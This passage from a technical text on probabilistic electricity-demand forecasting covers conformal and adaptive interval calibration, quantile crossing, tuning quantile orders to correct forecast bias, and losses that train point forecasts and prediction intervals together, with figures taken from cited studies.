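The argument from ranks requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the data is equally probable. Electricity demand is far from exchangeable. Demand in January resembles demand in February more than in July, errors persist from hour to hour, and the level drifts over the years. If the calibration set covers a mild year and the next year is harsh, the new scores will tend to rank high and coverage will fall below 90%.

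A common response is to calculate Q from a rolling window of recent scores. Lebedev, Das and colleagues tested this in *Analyzing Uncertainty Quantification in Statistical and Deep Learning Models* (2025), using German day-ahead electricity prices from December 2023 to November 2024. They put a symmetric interval around a point forecast and set its width from recent absolute errors at the same hour of the day, so their version doesn't adjust trained quantile bounds. Their neural networks output a normal distribution, and their linear models forecast prices from past prices, expected load and renewable generation. All the intervals in the table had a target coverage of 90%.

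| Method | Achieved coverage | Average width (EUR) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 81.5% | 58.8 |
| Neural network, conformal interval | 87.9% | 66.7 |
| Ten networks, pooled distributions | 85.8% | 62.9 |
| Ten networks, conformal interval | 87.7% | 64.0 |
| Linear models combined by quantile regression | 88.6% | 54.1 |
| Linear models, conformal interval | 91.4% | 52.8 |

The conformal step removed most of the single network's coverage shortfall but widened its intervals by 13%. It also reduced the standard deviation of coverage between training runs from 3.6 points to 0.4. The average pinball loss over 99 quantiles improved by only 1%, from 6.39 to 6.33, which again shows how weakly the loss reflects coverage. Coverage remained about two points below the 90% target, possibly because a rolling window lags behind changes in volatility. The linear models had better point forecasts, and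 their conformal intervals were narrower, with coverage closer to the target.

Gibbs and Candès took a different approach in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), which adjusts the target itself after every outcome. Let a be the miss rate used for the next interval, starting at 0.10, and let η be a small step size. After each outcome, the update is

new a = old a + η · (0.10 − miss),

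where miss is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside. With η = 0.05, each miss lowers a by 0.045, which widens the next interval, and each hit raises it by 0.005. Nine hits cancel one miss, so a settles only if one outcome in ten is a miss.

The method doesn't assume exchangeability. If a falls to zero or below, the interval becomes infinitely wide and can't miss, and if a reaches 1, the interval is empty and must miss. The value of a therefore stays between −η and 1 + η. Adding up the updates over T outcomes shows that the average miss rate differs from 10% by at most (0.9 + η)/(ηT). For one update a day over a year and η = 0.05, the limit is 5.2 percentage points. This limit holds for any sequence of outcomes and shrinks as T grows. But it applies only to the long-run average, so intervals that are too wide in summer and too narrow in winter could still satisfy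 it.

Coverage during extreme weather would be a more demanding test. Debnath and Mia (2026), in *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids*, report 90.4% coverage for 90% intervals on a US grid, with 89.6% in heatwaves and 90.1% in cold snaps. They trained seven quantiles on the pinball loss and then recalibrated them. But parts of the paper's literature review are nonsensical, so these figures deserve little weight until someone reproduces them.

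### Tuned orders or a conformal adjustment

Tuning the orders takes several training runs, while a conformal adjustment takes one run and a sort. The forecaster can shorten the search by adjusting the orders proportionally. If 6.6% of validation outcomes fall below a bound trained on order 0.05, a sensible next try is 0.05 × 5/6.6, or about 0.038. The tuned orders don't guarantee coverage, and the validation data can be misleading, as the context version's results for 2018 suggest.

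Tuned orders can widen intervals in proportion to the uncertainty the model has learned, whereas conformalized quantile regression adds the same Q everywhere. In the example with errors of 2 GW in winter and 1 GW otherwise, suppose a network has learned this difference but makes all its intervals too narrow, at ±1.3 standard deviations. A Q of 0.4 GW restores 90% coverage for the year, but coverage is 86.6% in winter and 91.1% in the other seasons. More extreme orders that moved every bound to ±1.64 standard deviations would give 90% in every season.

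The scale of the data matters for the same reason. Average hourly demand in the data of Smyl and colleagues ranges from 383 MWh in Montenegro to 58,941 MWh in Germany, so a single Q in megawatt-hours would be very large for Montenegro or negligible for Germany. We can avoid this by dividing by average demand, as the combined loss already does, before calculating the scores. Another option is to calculate a separate adjustment for each country or season, but each group then needs its own calibration data, with at least nine scores for a 90% interval and many more for a stable result.

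The two corrections work well together. A forecaster can tune the orders until the miss rate at each end is roughly right across seasons, then use a rolling conformal adjustment to correct the remaining error and follow later drift. If the orders change again, the adjustment needs a new calibration, because Q compensates for the errors of one particular set of bounds.

### When the bounds cross

The combined loss does not force the lower bound below the point forecast or the upper bound above it. The true quantiles are always in order, but a network estimates each with its own error, so the estimates can cross. This is most likely for inputs unlike the training data. Suppose the median line starts 1.6 GW above the lower bound and rises by 1.00 GW per degree of cold, while the lower bound rises by 1.05 GW per degree. The lines meet at 32 degrees of cold, and beyond that the lower bound is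 above the median.

Crossing should be rare with three widely spaced quantiles. For a normal outcome, the 0.05 quantile lies 1.64σ below the median, so the errors would have to be very large to reverse the order of the two estimates. The quantiles of order 0.50 and 0.51 are 0.025σ apart, so small errors can reverse their order. Romano and colleagues found that bounds of order 0.05 and 0.95 crossed very infrequently, even in networks without any safeguard against crossing. Rodrigues and Pereira counted hundreds of thousands of crossings, but they used separately trained networks for many quantiles.

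The simplest remedy is to sort the outputs, so that the lowest becomes the lower bound and the highest the upper bound. Sorting can only reduce the unweighted sum of pinball losses. The loss of a forecast c at order q equals

q · (y − c) + max(c − y, 0),

and swapping two forecasts leaves the total of the second parts unchanged. The total of the first parts is lower when the higher forecast goes with the higher order. Suppose that the lower bound is 19.7 GW and the median 19.5. Swapping them reduces the sum of their losses by (0.5 − 0.05) × 0.2 = 0.09, whatever the outcome. This doesn't always hold for the weighted loss. At γ = 0.3, the swap increases the combined loss if demand turns out below 19.5 GW, because an error in the median then costs more than the same error in the bound.

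Smyl and colleagues found that sorting greatly improved the accuracy of their any-quantile network, which produces many closely spaced quantiles. Romano and colleagues tried a similar rearrangement on bounds of order 0.05 and 0.95. It reduced the average width of the unadjusted network's intervals from 1.49 to 1.41 and left coverage about the same.

Sorting changes the point forecast whenever it swaps the median with a bound. An operator who trusts the median more can leave it at 19.5 GW and lower the bound to the same value. Isotonic regression instead replaces values in the wrong order with their average, here 19.6 GW for both. It finds the ordered values closest to the original outputs in squared distance. By the same measure, the result is never further from the true quantiles than the original outputs were.

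A network can also prevent crossing by building its outputs from positive differences, like the two-quantile network described earlier. For three quantiles, it can output the point forecast m and two numbers a and b, and calculate the bounds as m − exp(a) and m + exp(b). The exponential is always positive, so the lower bound is always below m and the upper bound always above it. In the worked example, where m = 0.98, outputs of a = −3.51 and b = −2.81 give the bounds of 0.95 and 1.04. However, the bounds' errors then directly influence the point forecast during training, so γ can affect the forecast more if training stops early.

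Averaging correctly ordered outputs keeps them in order, but a conformal adjustment can create a crossing. If Q is −0.3 GW and tomorrow's interval is only 0.5 GW wide, moving both bounds inward by 0.3 GW reverses them. The forecaster should therefore check the order of the three numbers last, after averaging and any coverage adjustment.

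## Correcting forecast bias with the quantile order of the point forecast

Changing the centre order q* raises or lowers the point forecast, just as changing the bound orders moves the ends of the interval. A forecaster first trains the model with q* at 0.5 and compares its point forecasts with validation data. If the forecasts tend to be too high, the forecaster retrains with q* below 0.5, and if they tend to be too low, with q* above 0.5.

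If errors are normal with standard deviation σ, order q* puts the forecast at a distance of zσ from the median, where z is the standard normal quantile of order q*. The expected absolute error is then

σ · [2φ(z) + z · (2Φ(z) − 1)],

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the normal distribution function. The table shows how far each order moves the forecast, and how much the move costs if the original forecast was already the true median.

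| Centre order | Shift of the forecast | Rise in expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | −0.025σ | 0.03% |
| 0.45 | −0.126σ | 0.8% |
| 0.40 | −0.253σ | 3.2% |
| 0.35 | −0.385σ | 7.3% |

The increase in expected absolute error grows roughly with the square of the shift, so a small correction changes accuracy very little, whether it is right or wrong. For example, a forecast that runs 0.1σ too high has an expected absolute error only 0.5% above the minimum.

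The better reason to remove a small bias is that it accumulates. Random hourly errors of 2% largely cancel over a year, but a bias of 0.25% would add up to about 1.3 TWh for German demand, which averages 58,941 MWh per hour in the data of Smyl and colleagues.

### Which bias?

Forecasters measure bias in several ways, and a forecast can be too high by one measure and too low by another. Suppose that demand is lognormal, so its logarithm is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The quantile of order q is then exp(μ + σz), where z is the standard normal quantile of order q. Four common aims each lead to a different order q.

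- **Least absolute error.** The best forecast is the median, exp(μ), which has order 0.5.
- **Zero mean error.** The forecast has to equal the mean, exp(μ + σ²/2). This gives z = σ/2 and an order of Φ(σ/2).
- **Zero mean percentage error (MPE).** The average of (Y − m)/Y is 1 − m · E[1/Y], which is zero when m = 1/E[1/Y]. For a lognormal outcome, E[1/Y] = exp(−μ + σ²/2), so m = exp(μ − σ²/2) and the order is Φ(−σ/2).
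- **Least mean absolute percentage error (MAPE).** Dividing each error by the outcome y gives that outcome a weight of 1/y. The best forecast is the median of the reweighted distribution, which is again lognormal, but with a log mean of μ − σ². The forecast is therefore exp(μ − σ²), with order Φ(−σ).

A log standard deviation of 0.03 is realistic for day-ahead load. One of 0.2 suits a much less predictable quantity.

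| Aim | Order | σ = 0.03 | σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero mean error | Φ(σ/2) | 0.506 | 0.540 |
| Least absolute error | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Zero MPE | Φ(−σ/2) | 0.494 | 0.460 |
| Least MAPE | Φ(−σ) | 0.488 | 0.421 |

The next table shows the effect of this choice at σ = 0.2. The median outcome is 100, and errors are actual minus forecast, so a negative value means forecasts are too high.

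| Order | Forecast | Mean error | MPE | Mean absolute error | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.540 | 102.0 | 0 | −4.1% | 16.25 | 16.6% |
| 0.500 | 100.0 | +2.0 | −2.0% | 16.17 | 16.2% |
| 0.460 | 98.0 | +4.0 | 0 | 16.25 | 15.9% |
| 0.421 | 96.1 | +5.9 | +2.0% | 16.48 | 15.8% |

The perfect median forecast, in the second row, is too low by 2.0 units when measured by the mean error and too high by 2.0% when measured by the MPE. Neither result comes from a fault in the model. The mean error is positive because the distribution has a long upper tail, and the MPE is negative because a given miss is a larger percentage of a low outcome than of a high one.

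The same effect appears in real load data. Smyl and colleagues compared their models with a naive forecast that repeats the demand of seven days earlier. The week-to-week differences in demand nearly cancel over a year, so this forecast has almost no mean error. Yet its MPE in 2018 was −0.26%. Its percentage errors had a standard deviation of 7.91%, and for lognormal errors with that standard deviation the formula σ²/2 gives an MPE of about −0.31%. A forecaster who saw only the MPE could wrongly conclude that the naive forecast is too high on average.

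### Repairing a median or choosing another target

An order other than 0.5 can correct a model whose median forecast isn't the median on new data, or it can replace the median with a different target, such as the forecast with the least MAPE. The share of validation outcomes below the forecasts shows whether the median needs correcting. If half of the outcomes fall below the forecasts of a model trained at order 0.5, the median is right even if its MPE is −2%, and a lower order would only change the target. If 54% fall below, the median forecast is too high.

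In the second case, the model's output behaves like the 0.54 quantile, which for normal errors lies 0.1σ above the median. An order of 0.46 lowers the forecast by the same distance, so it is a sensible next try. After retraining, about half of the validation outcomes should fall below the forecasts, so the forecaster can still present the forecasts as medians. A forecast deliberately lowered to reduce the MAPE needs a different label, because it will score slightly worse than the true median on absolute error or as the median in a weighted interval score.

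The forecaster can use the size of the errors to estimate the order that brings the MPE to zero. If the MPE is −0.8% and the percentage errors have a standard deviation of 4%, the forecast has to fall by about 0.2 standard deviations, which corresponds to an order of 0.42. This is only a starting value, because a network that overfits learns too narrow a spread, so changing the order moves its forecast less than calculated.

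If the model's whole predicted distribution is too high, lowering the centre order corrects only the point forecast. Too many outcomes still fall below the lower bound, so the bounds need to be checked separately. Smyl and colleagues point out that changing the bound orders can correct the bounds in the same way.

### The M4 orders and the logarithm

Smyl had first considered the plain absolute error as the training loss for his M4 point forecasts. He noticed their upward bias in backtests, in which he withheld the last part of each series and forecast it, and chose these orders instead:

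| Series | Centre order | Shift for normal errors |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 0.45 | −0.126σ |
| Weekly | 0.47 | −0.075σ |
| Monthly, daily, hourly | 0.49 | −0.025σ |
| Yearly | 0.50 | none |

The competition's accuracy measures give little reason to aim below the median. One was the absolute error divided by a scale that is known in advance, which the median minimises. The other was the symmetric MAPE (sMAPE), which divides the absolute error by the average of forecast and outcome. For a single forecast it equals

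200 · tanh(|ln y − ln m| / 2),

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, a function that rises steadily from 0 towards 1. The measure therefore depends only on the size of the error in the logarithm. If the outcome is lognormal, its logarithm is symmetric around the log of the median, and the median is again the best forecast. The M4 orders look like repairs of medians that were too high, rather than a change of target.

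Taking logarithms shouldn't by itself bias a median forecast, because a median that is right on the log scale stays right after exponentiation. Smyl nevertheless wrote that his forecasts probably ran high because his networks worked with the logarithms of their inputs and outputs, while the final errors were measured on the original scale. Even with squared error, which targets the mean, the logarithm would have made the forecasts too low.

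Two details of the entry also suggest that the logarithm didn't cause the bias. The yearly models also used it and needed no correction. Smyl also reports that the M4 prediction intervals had the same upward bias, with fewer outcomes above the upper bound than below the lower one. Taking logarithms can't change whether an outcome lies above or below a bound, so the bounds were misplaced on both scales.

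The logarithm can still raise the average forecast in a more limited way. Suppose a network's output is wrong by 0.1 on the log scale, too high half of the time and too low the other half. After exponentiation, the forecasts are 10.5% too high or 9.5% too low, or 0.5% too high on average. Averaging many copies of a network after exponentiation preserves this excess. The excess lowers the MPE, but single forecasts are still too high only half of the time if the network errors are as likely to be upward as downward and are independent of the outcomes. Slower growth after the training period would explain the interval misses better, though this can't be confirmed from Smyl's figures.

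### Monthly demand and a percentage-weighted loss

A much larger correction appears in work on N-BEATS, the network for single time series that Caljon and colleagues later used in their weighting experiments. Oreshkin, Dudek and colleagues (2020), in *N-BEATS neural network for mid-term electricity load forecasting*, predicted the monthly electricity demand of 35 European countries for the twelve months of 2014. Their loss for a forecast m and an outcome y is

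- 200 · q* · (y − m)/y when the outcome is at or above the forecast,
- 200 · (1 − q*) · (m − y)/y when it is below.

At order 0.5, the loss is the absolute percentage error. At order 0.35, if the outcome is 100, a forecast of 90 has a loss of 7 and a forecast of 110 has a loss of 13.

They tried quantile orders from 0.3 to 0.6 in steps of 0.05 and chose 0.35 because it gave the least bias on data from 2013. They chose all the other settings for the lowest MAPE. They trained the network 1,024 times with different random starting values and drew 100 ensembles of 64 networks each from these runs. They did the same with a plain pinball loss. The ranges in brackets run from the lowest to the highest value across the ensembles.

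| | Percentage-weighted loss, order 0.35 | Plain pinball loss |
|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 3.78 (3.70 to 3.85) | 4.01 (3.96 to 4.06) |
| MPE | −0.34 (−0.47 to −0.23) | −0.80 (−0.91 to −0.73) |

The ranges don't overlap, so random starting values can't explain the difference. But the comparison doesn't show how much the order contributed, because the two losses also weight countries differently and the paper's main text doesn't give the order used with the plain loss. If that order was also 0.35, the whole improvement comes from the percentage weighting, and if it was 0.5, the improvement combines the effects of both changes. Training with the percentage-weighted loss at 0.5 and at 0.35, and keeping everything else the same, would isolate the effect of the order.

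The weighting alone could have a large effect on the MAPE. Average monthly demand in Germany is 127 times that of Montenegro, so a plain pinball loss on unscaled demand would mostly reflect errors in large countries, whereas the MAPE counts all countries equally. A network trained on percentage errors therefore has a clear advantage on the MAPE at any quantile order.

Dividing by the outcome also changes the target, unlike dividing by average past demand, as the load models of Smyl and colleagues do. For a lognormal outcome, the percentage-weighted loss of order q* is smallest where z is σ below the normal quantile of order q*. With a log standard deviation of 0.05, roughly what a MAPE of 3.8% implies, order 0.35 in this loss corresponds to an ordinary quantile of order 0.33, which lies about 2% below the median.

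A network with the right median would therefore have had an MPE of about +2% after this correction. The observed MPE of −0.34% suggests that the uncorrected forecasts would have been about 2% too high, so order 0.35 mainly corrected an error in the network's median. The step size also limits how precise this correction can be, because moving from 0.40 to 0.35 lowers the forecast by about 0.7% at this level of uncertainty, twice the remaining bias.

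All ten models that Oreshkin and colleagues used for comparison also over-forecast in 2014, with MPEs ranging from −1.04% for exponential smoothing to −3.12% for a standard recurrent network. N-BEATS worked on the raw series and still needed a strong correction, which is further evidence against the logarithm as the general cause. A shared cause seems more likely, such as demand in many countries falling below the level expected from earlier years.

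#### The same order with different biases

In *3ETS+RD-LSTM*, Dudek, Pełka and Smyl forecast the same countries and year with a descendant of the M4 model. Both models used quantile order 0.4, but the MPE was −1.11% for the old model and −0.32% for the new one. The MAPE fell from 4.48% to 4.09%. The models differed mainly in how the data were prepared. The new model removes the trend and the changes in yearly variation from each series before passing it to the network, and separate exponential smoothing models forecast next year's average level and spread.

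Several models without any pinball correction changed in the same way. This kind of preparation moved a recurrent network's MPE from −3.12% to −1.41% and a fuzzy neighbourhood model's from −2.03% to −1.26%. But a simple neural network's bias grew from −1.37% to −1.71%. A forecaster who changes the data preparation therefore has to choose the centre order again.

A few very large over-forecasts produced most of the bias in the older of the two hybrid models, whose median percentage error was only −0.27%, against a mean of −1.11%. Lowering the quantile order moves every forecast down and leaves those few errors largely uncorrected, so it makes sense to look at the biggest errors before choosing an order.

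Dudek and colleagues call their new model the only unbiased one in their comparison because a t-test didn't reject a true mean error of zero (p = 0.44). With an MPE of −0.32%, that p-value implies a standard error of about 0.41 percentage points, so a true bias of −1% would also be compatible with the data. One year of monthly data is too little to distinguish a small bias from none. Oreshkin and colleagues draw the same conclusion about N-BEATS from a test at the 1% level. If the errors varied about as much, the plain pinball version, with an MPE of −0.80%, would have passed that test too.

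#### Later versions of the loss

Putz, Gumhalter and Auer (2021), in *A novel approach to multi-horizon wind power forecasting*, applied the idea to wind power forecasts for 15 European countries, from 15 minutes to 12 hours ahead. Their N-BEATS models also forecast too high in backtests, and they combined the pinball weights with the sMAPE. They advise keeping the order low to avoid over-forecasting, which is good advice for models with this bias, but a model that under-forecasts needs a higher order.

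For monthly demand, Kasprzyk, Pełka and colleagues (2024) add a normalised squared error to the percentage-weighted pinball loss in *Enhanced N-BEATS for Mid-Term Electricity Demand Forecasting*. They also modify the network, and they report the lowest MAPE, the lowest root mean square error and the least dispersed errors of the models they compared.

With this loss, the forecast no longer estimates the quantile given by the order, because both terms act on the same output. If the divisor in the squared error doesn't depend on the outcome, that term alone is minimized at the mean. In the lognormal example with σ = 0.2 and a median of 100, the percentage-weighted term alone, at order 0.35, would put the forecast at 89, and the squared term alone would put it at 102. The combined loss puts it between the two, depending on the weights. The forecaster can still use the order to adjust the bias,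 but only by trial and error.

### Small corrections in day-ahead load models

The three load models for 35 European countries needed only slight corrections. The table gives their centre orders and their results for 2018. The last two columns are estimates, calculated by assuming normally distributed errors and using the standard deviations of the percentage errors, which were 3.75%, 3.71% and 3.19%.

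| Model | Centre order | MPE in 2018 | Estimated effect of the order on MPE | Estimated MPE at order 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES-dRNN, ensemble | 0.49 | −0.20% | +0.09 | −0.29% |
| ES-adRNN, ensemble | 0.485 | −0.13% | +0.14 | −0.27% |
| Context version, ensemble | 0.525 | −0.25% | −0.20 | −0.05% |

Adjusting the order removed about a third to a half of the bias in the first two models. At this level of uncertainty, the skewness of a lognormal outcome would account for an MPE of only about −0.07%, so most of the uncorrected bias was probably a real tendency to forecast too high. But a forecaster with a perfect median would also choose orders of about 0.49 and 0.485 to reduce the MPE or the MAPE. Without the share of outcomes below the point forecasts, we can't fully separate correcting a real bias from reducing these error measures.

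The context version needed a correction in the other direction. Smyl and colleagues trained it on data from 2006 to 2015 and adjusted the centre order until the bias on data from 2016 and 2017 was close to zero. They arrived at an order of 0.525, which raises the forecasts. They then trained the final model on all the data up to 2017 and tested it on 2018, where its forecasts were too high.

The quantile order accounts for about 0.2 points of the final −0.25% bias. The estimate falls to 0.16 points if we derive the spread from the median absolute percentage error of 1.71%, which gives less weight to extreme errors. The uncorrected forecasts must have been about 0.2% too low in 2016 and 2017, but would have been slightly too high in 2018. Retraining the final model on two more years of data may explain part of this change. Whatever the cause, the bias changed by about as much as the order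 had corrected.

The mistake reduced accuracy very little. If the forecast was otherwise at the median, a shift of 0.063σ raises the absolute error by 0.2%, or about 0.004 percentage points on a MAPE of 1.93%. The context version was still the most accurate model in the comparison despite its larger bias. Classical ARIMA forecasts had large errors, with a MAPE of 3.30%, but the positive and negative errors almost cancelled, giving an MPE of −0.01%.

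These models provide another test of whether the logarithm explains the bias. Their loss compares forecasts and outcomes after exponentiation, so training and evaluation use errors on the same kind of scale. Two of the models still forecast too high, and the third forecast too low on its validation data.

#### The warning about overfitting

Smyl and colleagues left some bias in ES-adRNN because they expected that removing it could cause overfitting and reduce accuracy. They had taken the same view with ES-dRNN, where the data covered only two to three years of a strongly seasonal series. With so few winters, a quantile order that removes the bias completely may fit only the weather of those winters.

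They repeat the warning for the context version as their reason for leaving the MPE at −0.25%. The argument is less convincing there because, by the estimate above, an order of 0.5 would have reduced the bias in 2018 with practically no effect on accuracy. But nobody could have known this from the 2016 and 2017 data, and choosing the order on 2018 would have invalidated the test. The example supports a more cautious rule of correcting a bias only if it has the same sign in each validation year and is clearly larger than its variation between years.

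The order of tuning also matters. For the context version, Smyl and colleagues first brought the bias close to zero, then chose the other settings to minimize validation error. Changing the model or its data preparation can alter the bias, so the forecaster should check it again at the end.

### Subtracting the average past error

A simpler correction requires no retraining. If the forecasts were 0.1 GW too high on average in the validation data, the forecaster subtracts 0.1 GW from every new forecast. This removes the average error on the validation data exactly, whereas changing the quantile order only moves it in the right direction.

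Unlike subtracting a constant, lowering the quantile order shifts the forecasts more when the network predicts larger errors. In the earlier example, the network has learned that errors are twice as large in winter, with a standard deviation of 2 GW instead of 1 GW. An order of 0.46 therefore lowers its forecasts by 0.2 GW in winter and by 0.1 GW otherwise. If the forecasts were 0.1 GW too high all year, the winter forecasts are now 0.1 GW too low, and subtracting a constant would have been better. If they were 0.2 GW too high in winter and 0.1 GW too high otherwise, the order corrects both seasons. Validation errors calculated by season show which case applies.

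Correcting a median forecast by the average error moves it toward the mean. For the eleven equally likely demand values used earlier, the median forecast is 47 GW and the mean outcome is 48 GW. The average error (actual minus forecast) is therefore +1 GW, and adding it moves the forecast to 48 GW even though 47 GW was the correct median. To correct a biased median, the forecaster should instead add the median of the past errors. To remove an MPE, the forecaster should divide by the average ratio of forecast to outcome. With an MPE of −0.80%, this ratio is 1.008, and dividing every forecast by it brings the MPE on those data to zero.

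A changing bias is a problem for both methods. If daily percentage errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 3.2%, their average over two years has a standard error of 0.12 points for a single country. The standard error is larger if errors persist for several days. The forecaster can follow a slow drift by recalculating the average error every month from recent data, but a new centre order takes effect only after the next training run. Subtraction is therefore more practical for small biases in a forecasting system already in use. Changing the order is more useful when the bias grows with the uncertainty, or when the forecaster has to retrain the model anyway.

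If the bounds are too high by the same amount as the point forecast, the forecaster can subtract that amount from all three outputs. This keeps them in order and leaves the interval's width unchanged. Any conformal adjustment then needs recalculating.

### When errors in one direction cost more

Sometimes a forecast should run high or low on purpose. Operations researchers call the standard case the newsvendor problem. A newsvendor buys papers in the morning for €0.60 each and sells them for €1.00. Every unsold paper loses €0.60, and every missed sale forgoes €0.40. As in Koenker's example of unequal losses, the best choice is a quantile of demand, here the one of order 0.40/(0.40 + 0.60) = 0.4. In general, if each unit of shortage costs C_u and each unit of surplus costs C_o, the best order is

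q* = C_u / (C_u + C_o).

The expected cost is C_u + C_o times the expected pinball loss of this order, so minimising one minimises the other.

An electricity supplier faces a similar choice when it buys power a day ahead. Suppose each missing megawatt-hour costs €30 extra and each surplus one loses €10. The best quantile order is then 30/40 = 0.75. If demand errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1,000 MWh, the supplier should buy 674 MWh more than the median. Its expected cost is about €12,700 an hour, compared with €16,000 if it buys the median. This 20% saving is far larger than any accuracy gain from the small corrections in the load models.

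These purchases exceed demand three times out of four, and their MPE is clearly negative. Correcting this bias would move them back towards the median and lose the saving. The supplier should instead check whether 75% of validation outcomes fall below the forecast. If only 70% do, the forecasts are too low for their purpose, and the supplier should raise the quantile order used in training above 0.75, even though the forecasts already look too high on average.

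The costs have to be known and roughly proportional to the size of the miss. If a large shortage could cause a blackout, its cost per megawatt-hour rises with its size, and the formula no longer gives a single quantile order. Costs also change with market prices and differ between users of the same forecast. Moving the centre order to 0.75 would suit this supplier but mislead a colleague who needs the median for another purpose. It is safer to keep the point forecast at the median and give the network an extra output for the 0.75 quantile.

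## Other losses that train a point forecast and an interval together

With the combined loss, a forecaster sets coverage indirectly, by choosing two quantile levels. Some other losses measure coverage and width directly. Others allow the interval's position to be learned during training, or are used to fit the whole distribution of outcomes, from which the user reads a median and two bounds.

### Rewarding coverage and narrowness directly

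Pearce, Zaki and colleagues (2018), in *High-Quality Prediction Intervals for Deep Learning*, started from the requirement that intervals should be as narrow as possible while containing a given share of outcomes. For nominal coverage 1 − α and a batch of n outcomes, their quality-driven loss is

W + λ · n/(α(1 − α)) · max(0, (1 − α) − P)²,

where P is the share of the batch inside its intervals, W is the average width of the intervals that contain their outcome, and λ is a weight. The second part is zero once coverage reaches the target. Pearce and colleagues derived it by treating hits as independent events, which is doubtful for hourly demand, where misses cluster.

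Because P is a count, the loss is hard to minimise by gradient descent. Suppose the upper bound of a demand interval moves from 20.80 to 20.79 GW. The interval gets narrower, but P stays the same unless an outcome lies between these values, so gradient descent always narrows the interval. In a test with ten evenly spaced outcomes, the upper bound kept falling, even though the loss had its minimum in the right place.

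Pearce and colleagues therefore replaced each yes-or-no count with

S(s · (y − l)) · S(s · (u − y)),

where S is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and s is 160. With outcomes scaled to a standard deviation of 1, an outcome 0.01 inside a bound counts as 0.83 of a hit, and one 0.01 outside counts as 0.17. At a distance of 0.05 the count is almost exactly 1 or 0, so only outcomes very close to a bound can push it outward. This may be one reason why training was fragile and took two to ten times as many epochs as for networks that output a normal distribution.

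The weight λ changes the coverage at which the loss is lowest, because it multiplies only the penalty for low coverage. In the combined loss, γ multiplies the penalties for width and misses equally, so their ratio stays fixed. Suppose outcomes are normal, the target is 95% and each batch has 100 outcomes. Even with perfect bounds, many batches fall below 95% by chance, and wider intervals reduce the resulting penalties. The average loss is lowest at a true coverage of about 97.2% for λ = 4, 97.9% for λ = 15 and 98.3% for λ = 40. Pearce and colleagues used all three values, with 15 as the default. The units matter too, because switching from gigawatts to megawatts multiplies the width by 1,000 and leaves the penalty unchanged.

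The loss also rewards intervals that miss more often in some periods than in others. In the earlier example, errors have a standard deviation of 2 GW in winter and 1 GW in the rest of the year. If overall coverage has to be 90%, the average width is lowest when the intervals cover about 82% of outcomes in winter and 93% in the rest of the year. That average is 2% lower than with 90% coverage in every season. Pinball loss doesn't reward this unevenness, because the loss for each hour depends only on that hour's bounds.

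Pearce and colleagues compared ensembles trained on their loss with ensembles that output a normal distribution, using ten public datasets and a target coverage of 95%. They report that their loss gave intervals 11.6% narrower on average. This average leaves out two datasets on which their intervals were 33% and 9% wider, though with coverage nearer the target. It includes a 43% reduction on a dataset of only 308 yacht measurements, and the average reduction on the other seven datasets is 7%.

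### Adding a point forecast

The quality-driven loss produces no point forecast, and the middle of the interval is a poor substitute when outcomes are skewed. *DeepPIPE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2020) adds a third output, m, to the network and a term, β · |y − m|, to the loss. If the three outputs are independent, the point forecast targets the median at any β above zero, just as the bounds of the combined loss keep their targets at any γ above zero. The forecaster still has to tune λ, which moves the bounds.

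Wang and colleagues set β to 1.5 and λ to 2, and tested the model on the electricity use of household appliances, recorded every ten minutes. For forecasts one step ahead, the point term reduced the average interval width by 8%, from 115.8 to 107.0. For three steps ahead, the average width was 119.2 without the point term and 116.5 with it, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. All these intervals covered about 93% of outcomes, more than the 90% target. For normal errors, reducing coverage from 93% to 90% would narrow an interval by 9%, so correcting the excess coverage could have narrowed the intervals as much as the point term did.

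Simhavev, Katz and Rokach (2020), in *PIVEN*, tied the point forecast to the bounds. Their network outputs l, u and a number v between 0 and 1, and the point forecast is

m = v · u + (1 − v) · l.

With bounds of 19.0 and 20.8 GW, v = 1/3 puts the point forecast a third of the way up the interval, at 19.6 GW. The point forecast can lie anywhere inside the interval but can't leave it. The loss is β times a variant of the quality-driven loss plus 1 − β times a point error such as the squared error, which targets the mean. If the network is flexible enough and the mean lies inside the best interval, β doesn't change the targets. But on a small artificial dataset, β = 0.99 gave the best intervals and the worst point forecasts, and β = 0.1 did the reverse.

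Simhayev and colleagues also compared the full design with two simpler ones, one with a separate point output and one that fixes the point at the middle of the interval. On a dataset of building energy needs, the root mean square error was 1.65 for the full design, 2.16 for the separate output and 2.27 for the midpoint. The full design and the separate output had almost the same interval widths on all ten datasets, so tying the outputs together helped the point forecast more than the interval. A separate output can in principle reach the same values, which suggests that the gain comes from easier training.

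The method didn't always perform best. When the task was to estimate age from 460,723 photographs of celebrities, ensembles with normal distributions had a lower mean absolute error (6.66 years against 7.03) and narrower intervals at the same 95% coverage.

### Shorter intervals for skewed outcomes

A 90% interval can split its misses unevenly between its two ends. For an exponential outcome with mean 1, the central interval, which leaves 5% of outcomes beyond each end, runs from 0.051 to 2.996. The shortest interval runs from 0 to 2.303. It is 22% narrower, but all its misses lie above the upper bound, so an operator who holds reserves up to that bound would run short twice as often as with the central interval. Training with the quality-driven loss pushes the bounds toward the shortest interval, whereas the pinball loss fits them to the quantiles the forecaster chooses.

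The difference between the shortest interval and the central one matters only when the outcome is strongly skewed. For a lognormal outcome with a log standard deviation of 0.2, the shortest interval is 2% narrower. At 0.03, a realistic value for day-ahead load, it is less than 0.1% narrower.

Pouplin, Jeffares and colleagues (2024), in *Relaxed Quantile Regression*, proposed a loss that fixes the coverage without naming the quantiles. Let κ = (y − l)(y − u), which is negative when the outcome is inside the interval. The loss is

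- (1 − α) · κ when the outcome is outside or on a bound,
- −α · κ when it is inside.

Setting the slopes with respect to both bounds to zero gives two conditions. The interval must contain a share 1 − α of outcomes, and the average outcome inside it must equal the average outcome outside it. The second condition does not describe the shortest interval, because when outcomes have a long upper tail, the upper bound must move far out before the two averages agree. Pouplin and colleagues add a term that can reward narrowness, but its weight needs tuning.

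Anand, Bandyopadhyay and Chandra (2024), in *Tube Loss*, instead divide the interval at a point d = r · u + (1 − r) · l, where r is between 0 and 1. Their loss is

- (1 − α) · (y − u) above the interval,
- α · (u − y) between d and the upper bound,
- α · (y − l) between the lower bound and d,
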